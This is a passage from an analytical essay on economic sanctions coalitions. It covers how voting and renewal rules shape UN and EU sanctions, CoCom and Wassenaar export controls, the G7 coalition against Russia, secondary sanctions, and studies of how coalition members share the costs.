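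The paper's preferred explanation is that the theory is at fault. Under this explanation, sanctions may do most of their damage while firms find new suppliers and customers, change their business or close, rather than impose a steady yearly loss. Lifting the sanctions later might bring little relief, since firms would have to pay to adjust again. A target that has already adjusted would therefore have little reason to concede.

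If this is right, how long a coalition lasts matters much less than Drezner believed. In the earlier illustration, the target would lose 20 by conceding. Suppose that by holding out it loses 6 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Its total loss is then 6 whether the coalition lasts one year or ten, so it holds out with or without institutional backing for the coalition.

Partners could still be valuable because the more suppliers join at the start, the harder it is for the target's firms to find replacements. If a broad, well-enforced embargo raised the cost of adjusting from 6 to 24, the target would do better to concede. An organisation would then help most by bringing members in quickly and making them enforce the rules. Keeping them in for years would add little. The historical survey *International Economic Sanctions* similarly concludes, from cases between Italy's invasion of Ethiopia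 in 1935 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, that gradual escalation and weak enforcement let targets adapt instead of complying.

The argument fits some goods better than others. The Soviet Union replaced much of the American grain it lost within a year because other countries grew it too. A product that nobody else makes would be harder to replace, and the losses could last as long as the sanctions. Iraq's losses in the early 1990s seem too large to treat as a brief cost of finding new customers, since the embargo closed off nearly all of its oil market.

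Morgan and Kobayashi cite an earlier finding that when targets change their policy under sanctions, they tend to do so within months. This would be expected if the main cost comes early, but it also fits Drezner's theory, because a target convinced that a coalition will last has no reason to wait before conceding. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know what targets expected of the coalition when they decided, and neither the TIES variables nor the test of the six predictions includes that.

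## How voting and renewal rules decide whether backing lasts

An organisation's backing for sanctions can expire even when every member keeps its commitments. In 1982 the European Community's ban on Argentine imports was due to lapse on 17 May, so Britain had to bargain to extend it. If the ban had continued until members voted to lift it, Italy and Ireland would have had to win that vote to end it. Members often cannot agree during a long campaign, and a default rule then determines whether sanctions continue or end.

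The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Under the UN Charter, a decision on sanctions needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can therefore protect the target by vetoing new or renewed sanctions, or keep existing sanctions in force by vetoing a decision to lift them.

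| Measure | If members cannot agree | Who can bring that about |
|---|---|---|
| UN embargo on Iraq, from 1990 | It continues | Any permanent member, by vetoing its removal |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia, from 2014 | They end | Any EU member, by refusing renewal |
| UN expert panel on North Korea, from 2009 | The panel ends, but the sanctions continue | Any permanent member, by vetoing renewal |
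| UN sanctions on Iran, under the 2015 nuclear deal | They return after a participant complains | The complaining participant, unless nine members vote to keep the relief and no permanent member vetoes it |

### Iraq: sanctions that needed a vote to end

Resolution 661 of August 1990 imposed the embargo on Iraq without an end date. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Either the United States or Britain could block that agreement on its own, which the legal scholar David Caron called a reverse veto. The Council also committed to reviewing parts of the embargo every sixty days, but the embargo stayed in force whatever members said at the reviews.

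China and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia later took, voted for the embargo on Iraq, but by the end of the 1990s both China and Russia objected to it. In *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, Peez and Scherzinger (2025) find that China criticised the Iraq sanctions more often than any others in the 1990s, and that Russia's objections later in the decade were largely about the harm to Iraqi civilians. Neither could end the embargo, but governments that disliked it could stop enforcing it. Jordan bought Iraqi oil throughout the 1990s, Turkish traders trucked it over the border, and Syria imported it by pipeline from late 2000.

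The reverse veto also weakened Iraq's reason to comply. In the earlier illustration, the target loses 20 by conceding and 50 by holding out against a coalition with institutional backing. Suppose it sees a chance q that a permanent member will keep the sanctions going after it concedes, at the same expected loss of 50. Conceding then costs

20 + 50q,

which is less than 50 only if q is below 0.6. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq complied on weapons. Iraqi leaders had good reason after that to put q high. The Council lifted the trade embargo in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

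### Russia: sanctions that need a vote to continue

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia have the opposite default. The 2014 decision behind them has an expiry date, so they lapse unless the members agree unanimously to extend them. Until 2026 the members had to do this every six months. The last six-month renewal ran to 31 July 2026, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

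Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, repeatedly threatened to delay or block sanctions renewals to win concessions from other governments, according to the Kyiv Independent. In January 2025, Hungary agreed to a renewal after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. Slovakia held up a package of new sanctions that summer while it sought assurances about gas. A veto on renewal was more powerful than one on new sanctions because it would have ended the sanctions already in force.

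In Martin's theory, issue linkage helps the leading sender win reluctant partners' support for sanctions. But when sanctions expire unless every member agrees to renew them, a reluctant partner can use the same linkage to demand concessions from everyone else. If sanctions instead continued until every member agreed to ease them, that leverage would shift to whichever member most wanted to keep them.

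Even so, EU members renewed the sanctions more than twenty times in a row. An expiry date gives a hesitant government a chance to leave, but the government must still want to take it. Openly ending the whole Union's sanctions would have hurt Hungary more than holding out for a concession and then agreeing.

In March 2026, only 25 of the 27 EU leaders supported a joint text on Ukraine, as EEAS records. After a change of government in Hungary, all 27 adopted conclusions on Ukraine in June for the first time since March 2025, according to Agence Europe's *At twenty-seven, Europeans decide to extend economic sanctions against Russia* (2026). They also agreed to extend the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six. The German report *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) says the old six-monthly vote gave critical states an opportunity for blackmail. The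 sanctions now run until 31 July 2027, according to the official notice, EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

A longer term between renewal votes can also lead the target to concede. Suppose the target loses 4 a year under sanctions, would lose 20 by conceding, and each renewal has a one-in-eight chance of failing. With a vote every six months, its expected loss from holding out is 2 divided by 1/8, or 16, so it waits. With a vote every year, the expected loss is 4 divided by 1/8, or 32, so it concedes. This assumes that a longer extension is no harder to agree on. If the chance of failure at each yearly vote rose above one in five, holding out would again be the better choice for the target.

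### Moves away from unanimity

The twelve-month term halves the number of renewal votes but leaves each member's veto intact. In December 2025 the EU went further with one measure, keeping the Russian central bank's reserves frozen under an emergency economic provision of its treaties that requires only a qualified majority (55 per cent of members, representing 65 per cent of the population). Hungary and Slovakia opposed the step but could not block it, and the freeze no longer depends on periodic renewals.

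In September 2026, eleven EU members, including France, Germany and Spain, asked the bloc's foreign policy chief to explore wider use of qualified-majority voting. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports that they also wanted to stop members from tying foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes. Keohane and Martin considered such a link, between the embargo on Argentina and the Community budget, to be the institution's main contribution in 1982.

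The eleven also proposed more "constructive abstention", under which a member lets a decision pass without having to apply it. That would give a reluctant government roughly what Italy and Ireland obtained over Argentina. The sanctions would continue, but with a gap in them. How much the gap matters would depend on how much the abstaining state trades with the target, and it would matter a great deal if that state were the target's main customer.

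In October the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, proposed more majority voting on sanctions, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian state outlet citing the news agency RBC. Germany has sought majority decisions on financial aid to Ukraine in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, a plan that does not cover sanctions, as krone.at's *Berlin will Vetos gegen Ukraine-Hilfe verhindern* reports. Both remain proposals. Moving sanctions to majority voting under the existing treaties would take a unanimous decision, so any government could block the change.

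### North Korea: permanent sanctions, temporary monitors

The UN sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel disbanded the following month, but the sanctions stayed in force.

Russia's veto of a draft resolution in August 2023 ended the Mali sanctions as well as their panel, because the sanctions themselves needed yearly renewal. In North Korea's case, the United States could use its own veto to preserve the sanctions but not the monitors.

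In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European states. According to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team relies on information from its member governments and on open sources, and acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the media. Before publishing the report, it notified 35 countries and offered them a chance to reply.

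Russia can't veto this team, but the team lacks the credibility that Russian participation would give it. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so their governments could not easily dismiss a finding those experts had signed. North Korea called the new team's September 2026 report illegal (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026). That objection is weak evidence against the team, because North Korea also rejects the UN resolutions themselves. The eleven governments' own joint statement is a better indication of what they think they have lost. It urges the Council to restore the old panel with the same strength and structure (British foreign ministry, FCDO, *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*).

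The arrangement was still working in late October 2026, when the EU and eleven countries, including the United States and South Korea, reaffirmed their monitoring of the sanctions. They also welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

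### Iran: sanctions that one participant could restore

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions, so they included a procedure, known as snapback, that a veto could not stop. Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions, but a participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep the relief in place. Russia and China would need to win that vote to keep the sanctions from returning, and a Western permanent member could veto the resolution.

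The power to restore the sanctions through snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August, seven weeks before that date, according to CSIS's *CRINK Diplomatic Ties*. Iran Daily reports that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted together in the Council votes that followed. Their four votes were well short of the nine they needed, so the outcome did not depend on a veto. Britain said the process finished on 28 September and revived six earlier resolutions, according to El Balad (2026), an Arabic-language outlet.

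Russia and China deny that any of this had legal effect. In *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, the Iranian agency Mehr News reports the Russian ambassador's argument that snapback was never activated and the old resolutions were never restored. Both governments also say that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule, which took the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. The British ambassador maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member.

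After that, what each side could block depended on the kind of decision. Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the Iran sanctions committee in March 2026 and again on 10 September. Both attempts failed because agenda votes are procedural and cannot be vetoed. Restoring enforcement was harder. The Council had not agreed who should chair its subsidiary bodies, so the Iran committee had no chair. Diplomats said China and Russia had also rejected the eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed for the expert panel in April, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

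On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate beyond 26 September. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, so the mandate ended before the panel had any members. The National describes the committee as unable to do any work. El Balad reports that American diplomats had told the Council a week before the vote that the committee was functioning and had considered requests for exemptions, but even by their account it had no investigators.

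As of December 2026, the legal status of the restored sanctions is therefore contested, and no UN panel monitors them. France has promised to study how to enforce them. One possibility, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), is a team outside the UN, modeled on the one for North Korea, with France, Germany, Britain and the United States as members. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't take over the monitoring because it inspects nuclear material, not arms shipments or frozen accounts. It has also been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025.

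Snapback solved the problem its designers had foreseen by restoring the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent. But appointing a chair, setting up a panel and giving the panel a mandate each required further agreement, and no default rule favoured enforcement if members failed to agree.

### How Russian and Chinese positions shifted

A voting or renewal rule that seems safe while members agree may become dangerous once they disagree. To track how agreement changed in the Security Council, Peez and Scherzinger collected 6,044 speeches on UN sanctions from 1992 to 2023 and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify each speaker's position as supportive, neutral or opposed.

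| Period | Russia: supportive | Russia: opposed | China: supportive | China: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 43.4% | 32.6% | 29.0% | 54.5% |
| 2000–2009 | 51.7% | 19.8% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 32.1% | 46.9% | 26.0% | 34.1% |
| 2020–2023 | 16.9% | 66.1% | 29.4% | 41.9% |

Russia's position changed most. Peez and Scherzinger date its open opposition to 2011–2014, when the Libyan and Syrian wars divided the Council and Western states imposed sanctions on Russia over Crimea. They think American reliance on unilateral sanctions also contributed.

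China's record is less of a reversal than the paper's summary suggests. A larger share of its speeches opposed sanctions in the 1990s than in the 2020s, but the number of speeches grew. Before 2019, China had never given more than 17 speeches touching on UN sanctions in a year, but it gave 46 in 2022 and 38 in 2023.

These dates help explain why the designs differ. The Council created the North Korea panel in 2009, at the end of Russia's most supportive decade, when yearly renewal must have looked like a formality. Diplomats negotiated snapback in 2015, after Russia had become less supportive, and they assumed that a hostile member would use its veto.

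Elected members have not followed Russia and China. Those from outside the West supported UN sanctions in 55.4 per cent of their speeches and opposed them in 10.5 per cent, and the paper finds no substantial decline in recent years. Western elected members supported them in 76.6 per cent. The September 2026 vote on Iran fits this pattern, with eight of the ten elected members voting for the panel. Support in a speech may still hide reservations. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* reports that African diplomats often resent how little Western members consult them about the effects of UN sanctions in Africa.

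The classifications contain many errors. In a sample of 100 speeches, the model agreed with the human coding 76.4 per cent of the time. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.6, a measure of agreement beyond chance, which the paper calls very high but many researchers would call moderate. Differences of a few percentage points between periods therefore mean little. But random errors of this size could hardly produce the rise in Russian opposition from 20 to 66 per cent, because they would tend to make the periods look more alike.

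### A live obligation and a kept one

Default rules directly affect whether a sanctions obligation stays in force, but only indirectly affect whether states comply with it. Supporters can keep the obligation in force just by preventing a vote that would end it, while compliance requires governments to search cargoes, close accounts and prosecute their own firms year after year.

North Korean labour abroad shows that a sanctions obligation can remain in force without full compliance. In 2017 the Security Council barred states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and required them to send existing workers home by the end of 2019. The FCDO statement estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 workers remain abroad, including about 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, and that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The deadline passed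 more than four years before Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, so the loss of the panel can't have caused the original failure to comply, although it may have made later violations easier to deny.

The same figures also suggest that the obligation restrains some states. Subtracting the Chinese and Russian estimates from the total leaves only about 600 to 1,300 workers in all other countries, and one might expect more if the ban had no effect there. However, some of those governments may never have wanted many North Korean workers, and investigators may miss small groups.

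An active UN mandate may matter most to governments that would not otherwise follow the United States or the European Union. Peez and Scherzinger find that non-Western elected members of the Security Council increasingly oppose unilateral sanctions but continue to support UN ones. If everyone agreed that the Council's sanctions on Iran had lapsed, a Western embargo with the same terms would probably lose the support of some of these states. Russia and China therefore have a reason to contest the legal status of the UN sanctions, even though they already decline to apply them.

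The EU's sanctions on Russia have the weaker legal default because they could end at any renewal, but they bind firms directly while they last. The Iraq embargo was sturdier in law, but its opponents could ignore it while they waited for it to end.

### The case for sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless members renew it. The strongest argument for one is that the people who suffer from sanctions have no vote on whether they continue. Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, argue that the Iraq embargo contributed to a severe economic contraction, damage to water and sanitation systems, and widespread deprivation. Later research has disputed some of the best-known figures for child deaths, but not that civilians suffered. The UN set up its oil-for-food programme in 1995, nearly five years after the embargo began. An expiry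 rule would have forced the embargo's supporters to defend its effects far sooner or lose it.

Sunset clauses can also make an offer of relief more believable. With q at 0.8 in the Iraqi example, the target loses 60 by conceding and 50 by holding out, so it refuses. If an expiry date brought q down to 0.2, it would lose only 30 by conceding. Sanctions imposed by coalitions outside the UN have a similar problem. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) finds that these sanctions too often stay in place because governments planned no way to ease them. It recommends agreeing on steps towards relief at the outset and reviewing the effects regularly, perhaps every year.

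However, every expiry date gives the target a reason to hold out and lets a reluctant member demand concessions in return for its vote to renew. In the Security Council, any permanent member can end the sanctions alone by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did over Mali. Advocates of sunset clauses who have Iraq in mind tend to worry about a sender that refuses to lift sanctions, while critics worry about a permanent member that protects the target.

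One compromise is to set different defaults for different sanctions. An arms embargo could continue until the Council lifts it, while bans that affect a whole economy could lapse unless the Council renews them. Humanitarian exemptions should last at least as long as the sanctions they soften. In 2022 Resolution 2664 exempted humanitarian work from UN asset freezes, but for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda the exemption was set to expire after two years. Resolution 2761 removed that deadline in December 2024.

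Millar and Tilahun propose adding humanitarian assessments before broad measures begin and at regular intervals afterwards. These would cover indirect harm, such as when banks refuse even lawful business with the target. Independent experts could then recommend changing or suspending a measure. The sixty-day reviews of the Iraq embargo show that a review needs some consequence. If a finding of serious harm suspended the relevant ban unless members voted to keep it, the sanctions' supporters would have to respond to the evidence. But if appointing the experts required the consent of every permanent member, either side could prevent the review by refusing to approve any.

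## Coalitions that lasted without a treaty organisation

For more than forty years, Western governments restricted strategic exports to communist states through a committee that had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Since 2022, a coalition led by the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has sanctioned Russia without a Security Council mandate, which Russia would have vetoed. That both coalitions lasted is hard to reconcile with Drezner's view that coalitions without institutional backing break up easily.

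### A gentlemen's agreement in Paris

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 and closed in March 1994. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that CoCom's members had ever put their understanding in writing. No law obliged them to attend or to follow the committee's decisions. Seven states took part at first, and membership grew to include every NATO country except Iceland, along with Japan and Australia.

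Members kept three shared lists of controlled goods. The munitions and nuclear lists caused little argument. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items on this list, sold others only in limited quantities, and monitored how buyers used the rest.

A firm that wanted to sell a banned item needed an exception, which its government requested at the members' weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the request, so the ban stayed in place if members disagreed. This reassured exporters, because a French manufacturer that lost a Soviet order knew that a British rival couldn't get permission to fill it unless France agreed.

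CoCom's secrecy fits badly with Martin's argument about public commitments, because voters can't punish a government for breaking a promise they never heard about. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions a suggestion that publicity might have forced some members to withdraw, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws. But the other member governments knew about the promises and could punish a government that broke them, so audience costs may still have worked among allies.

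CoCom had no legal authority, but it met continuously, maintained common rules and settled disputes over individual sales. It is therefore good evidence that a coalition can last without a treaty, but not that it can last without an institution. Most of its members also belonged to NATO, so the committee's influence is hard to separate from the alliance's.

### Why cooperation rose and fell

The Office of Technology Assessment attributed CoCom's early cohesion to American economic leverage. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe was more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states.

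The United States never carried out this threat. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, finds that the State Department opposed coercing allies and prevailed. Officials used the act's provision for exceptions to continue aid. He gives more weight to the Korean War, which made European governments more afraid of a Soviet attack and more willing to restrict trade.

The Office of Technology Assessment's figures allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. The list was secret, so the item count is an estimate based on published national lists and interviews.

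| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 270 |
| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 170 |

Aid fell by more than half between 1949 and 1951, while the list tripled. By August 1954 aid was about the same as in 1951, but the war had ended and members had cut the list by more than a third. The timing favours Mastanduno's explanation. However, Congress was tying aid to export controls more explicitly during the war, so the threat to withhold aid may have become more credible even as the amount of aid shrank.

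The cuts of 1954 also benefited the United States. Mastanduno reports that, in a tacit exchange for shorter lists, the other members agreed to improve their enforcement. Shortening a list that members resent may therefore restrict more trade if they enforce what remains.

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* traces CoCom from broad economic warfare in its first decade to a narrower strategic embargo, which declined in the 1970s. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, but it accounted for about half of the exceptions granted between 1971 and 1975, partly because American firms led the world in computers, which were among the most frequently restricted goods.

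American governments also used the controls to bargain with Moscow. According to *The United States Defiant* (Mastanduno, 1991), the Nixon administration made no serious move to relax them until 1973, after it had won political concessions from the Soviets. The Carter administration added items to the American list to increase its leverage. Partners who had accepted the controls as a military precaution therefore had reason to question their purpose.

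In the 1980s the Reagan administration pushed its partners harder, most openly in the dispute over the Siberian pipeline. American aid had long since stopped giving it much influence over them, so it used access to American technology as leverage. Firms in Britain, West Germany, Spain and Sweden faced licensing delays and the threat of losing American components. CoCom tightened its controls, as did several suppliers outside it, including Sweden, Austria and South Korea. But new suppliers kept appearing, and by 1989 American officials were also negotiating with Indonesia, Malaysia, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil.

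### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The firms behind the best-known violation of CoCom's rules never asked for an exception. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The exporters got the machines out of Japan by describing them as a simpler model that the rules allowed.

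An employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in 1985. The committee had no inspectors, and the Japanese government at first accepted the exporters' denials. The affair became public in 1987, after American officials pressed Japan and Norway to investigate.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist states for a year and increased the penalties for breaking export law. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. In 1988 the US Congress banned most imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred its parent from most US government contracts for the same period. Nearly three years after the affair, according to the National Academies, Japan seemed committed to a far more rigorous export control system than it had ever had.

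The affair also changed the debate in the United States. A National Academy of Sciences report had encouraged advocates of looser controls earlier in 1987, but Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the disclosure set them back. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) treated the affair as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings.

CoCom's consent rule could stop a government from approving a sale, but a firm could evade the rule by lying to that government, and nobody knows how many such sales went unnoticed. In the Toshiba case, the punishment came from Japan and the United States, which had courts, customs officers and a market that Toshiba valued.

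### Wassenaar and national discretion

After the Cold War, CoCom's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which governments agreed on in December 1995. Like CoCom, it has shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each member decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale.

Members exchange information about exports they have refused. If one member refuses to sell a particularly sensitive item and another then makes essentially the same sale, the second is expected to notify the others, normally within about sixty days. By then the goods may have arrived. In the two-supplier example, this is like a state learning only after the contract is signed that its competitor has taken the whole market. A less cautious exporter may even learn of a customer from a notice of refusal.

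Wassenaar has no agreed target. Russia was a founding member, and changes to the control lists require consensus, so since 2022 Russia has been able to block new items. Several members have responded by coordinating new controls among themselves and adopting them under national law. Wassenaar's looser rules may have made it weaker than CoCom, but its members also had much less in common and might not have accepted stricter ones.

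### How the coalition against Russia works

*Coalitions of the willing* (Sossai, 2025) describes informal groups of states that pursue a common aim through separate national sanctions, sometimes coordinated through the G7. They gain speed and flexibility but risk uneven enforcement. The coalition against Russia largely fits this description, except that 27 of its members also act through the European Union.

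| Part of the coalition | What gives it force | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| G7 statements and shared lists of goods | Political agreement | Each government, for itself |
| American sanctions and export controls | American law and presidential orders | Mostly the president |
| Measures by Britain, Canada, Japan and others | National law | Each government |
| EU sanctions | Regulations that bind firms directly | EU members together, usually unanimously |

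Officials had prepared export controls before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The American rules covered American goods and many foreign goods made with American technology. Countries that adopted similar controls were exempt from many of these rules. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced matching controls and won an exemption within about a week.

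The exemption gave partners a reason to write and enforce their own rules instead of submitting to American ones. Nearly forty governments eventually took part. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan later agreed on a common list of about fifty categories of high-priority goods, including chips found in Russian weapons. Unlike CoCom's members, these governments can't block one another's licences.

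The oil price cap depended more directly on EU law. In June 2022 the EU adopted a law to stop its firms from insuring or financing shipments of Russian oil to other countries. American officials feared that this would remove so much oil from the market that prices would jump, so they proposed letting Western firms handle the oil if the buyer paid no more than a set price. The G7 finance ministers informally agreed to the idea in September, and the EU added it to its ban as an exception.

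EU members still had to agree unanimously on the price. Poland wanted a much lower figure, but in early December it accepted $60 a barrel after the others promised regular reviews to keep the cap at least 5 per cent below the market price. The cap gave the coalition influence over sales to countries that had not imposed sanctions, because Western companies insured most of the world's tankers.

Russia responded by moving more of its oil on old tankers with little or no Western insurance, known as the shadow fleet. By the autumn of 2023 its main export crude was selling above $60, but the cap stayed at $60 until 2025. The promised reviews could change the cap only if the partners agreed on a new price, so the old one stayed in force when they disagreed.

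### When American and European policy diverged

Between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and that October, the United States added almost no new sanctions on Russia, while the EU and Britain kept adding their own. The EU and Britain also wanted a lower oil price cap, which the United States would not support.

In July 2025 the EU and Britain lowered their caps to $47.60, with effect from September, while the United States kept the cap at $60. The EU also adopted a formula that resets its cap every six months to 15 per cent below the average market price, which brought it down to $44.10 in February 2026. The automatic reset solved the problem of the earlier reviews, which left the old price in place by default.

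The lower cap could work without American agreement because so many of the insurers and shipowners were European. Europeans found it harder to replace the American threat to punish banks and traders elsewhere.

The United States then moved ahead of its partners on another measure. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Britain had done so a week earlier, but the United States also threatened to penalise foreign companies that continued to deal with them. Germany needed an American licence to keep Rosneft's German refineries operating, Bulgaria needed one for a Lukoil refinery, and Hungary obtained a one-year exemption after its prime minister visited the White House. There was no common procedure for exceptions, so each of these allies had to negotiate its own.

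The coalition survived the American shift, and the EU kept renewing its economic sanctions. This is only partial evidence that an ad hoc coalition can last, because EU law bound 27 of the partners to one another. European governments also had stronger reasons of their own to continue, since Russia was fighting a war on their borders.

Drezner's theory is mainly about partners that leave the leading sender. In this case the leading sender, the United States, was less predictable than its partners, and an institution it didn't belong to kept many of them together. Most American sanctions rest on presidential orders, although a 2017 law lets Congress review major sanctions relief.

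### Compelling firms instead of persuading governments

Some analysts think the United States no longer needs to build coalitions. Eric Lorber made this argument in an essay summarised at the foot of Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*. He dates the change to 2005, when the United States began using its financial and technological power to isolate its targets. A foreign firm forced to choose between Iran and the United States will usually choose the United States. (He doubted that this would make the targets change their policies.)

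Such secondary sanctions can be powerful even if a bank's own government does not agree with them. Suppose the bank earns $2 a year from the target for every $100 it earns from business that requires access to the American financial system. Even a 5 per cent chance of losing that access means an expected loss of $5, which is more than the bank earns from the target, so it stops doing business with the target.

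In 2018, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions. Britain, France and Germany objected, and the EU forbade European firms to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway. The three governments set up a company called INSTEX to trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

Critics reply that coerced partners look for alternatives. If the bank in the example could move 80 per cent of its dollar business to another payment system, exclusion would cost it only 20. A 5 per cent risk of exclusion would then mean an expected loss of 1, and the bank would keep its business with the target. Building such a system for one small market is hardly worthwhile, but it becomes more attractive each time the leading sender uses the threat against another market.

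CoCom's history supports the critics. Mastanduno's 1991 essay reports considerable evidence that, by the mid-1980s, foreign firms were moving away from American suppliers in the sectors that export controls affected most. British officials at International Computers Ltd. complained that the United States had demanded licences even for the knowledge in the heads of American engineers the company had hired. INSTEX's failure suggests that finance is harder to escape than technology. A manufacturer can redesign its product without an American component, but a payment system is little use until many other firms join it.

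Compulsion also works poorly on firms that have little to lose in the United States. In December 2023, the American government threatened foreign banks over Russia's military trade. Large banks in China and Turkey became more cautious, but smaller ones with few American connections could still handle payments.

Pressure on governments is also uneven. In August 2025 the United States added a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, then withdrew it in February 2026 as part of a trade deal. China bought more Russian oil than India and faced no comparable tariff.

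Secondary sanctions can therefore replace some of what an institution does. They deter firms from taking trade that others have given up, but they last only as long as the leading sender wants them to.

### Who bears the losses

Compelling partners to take part does not settle how they share the costs. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023), whose simulations are summarised in Economic Policy, covers the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014. It first estimates how much the sanctions raised the cost of trade in each industry. It then uses those estimates in a model of the world economy with 141 countries and regions to calculate how real incomes would change with different coalition members.

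| Who imposes which sanctions | Iran's loss of real income | Russia's loss of real income |
|---|---|---|
| Actual coalition, actual measures | 1.90% | 1.44% |
| Actual coalition plus China, actual measures | 3.33% | 1.76% |
| All countries, actual measures | 4.88% | 2.49% |
| Actual coalition, complete embargo | 4.04% | 8.81% |
| All countries, complete embargo | 13.20% | 15.24% |

Adding members to the coalition would have hurt Iran somewhat more than tightening the measures. The existing members could have hurt Russia far more by imposing a full embargo than by persuading every other country to adopt the limited measures of 2014. A leading sender that concentrates on recruiting partners may overlook how much trade the existing ones still allow. But stricter measures would cost members more and give them a stronger reason to leave.

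The study also found that one country's sanctions do more damage when others impose them too. On average, a member's measures hurt Iran 20.2 per cent more and Russia 12 per cent more when that country joined an otherwise complete coalition than when it acted alone. The target had fewer places to divert its trade. Most of the coalition's effect, however, was the sum of what each member's sanctions would have done alone.

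Acting jointly reduced the members' own average losses from sanctions against Russia by 4.5 per cent compared with acting alone, but raised their losses from sanctions against Iran by about 15 per cent, because the members had banned Iranian oil and were competing with one another for replacements. Each new partner in an oil embargo can therefore make participation more expensive for the others.

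Equalising losses from the Russian sanctions would have required transfers worth 0.65 per cent of national product for Lithuania, 0.38 per cent for Estonia and 0.31 per cent for Latvia. For the Iranian sanctions, Greece would have needed the largest transfer relative to national product, at 0.15 per cent. The United States would have paid about $1.7 billion of the $2.9 billion fund for losses from the Iranian sanctions and $2.7 billion of the $4.9 billion fund for losses from the Russian sanctions. The Russian total is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly $1.4 billion to $8.4 billion.

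*New Study Reveals the Costs of Sanctions* (Bartsch, 2024), a press release on the published version, puts the Iranian fund at only $591 million. That figure doesn't fit the rest of the release, in which the United States, Britain and Canada pay about $5.7 billion into the two funds, which would together need only $5.4 billion.

Equal losses wouldn't necessarily keep partners in the coalition. The Baltic states lost the most from the sanctions on Russia relative to their size, but they have been among the strongest supporters because they fear Russia. A partner that cares less about the sanctions may leave even if its losses are small, and the side payment needed to keep it may be much larger than a transfer that only equalises losses.

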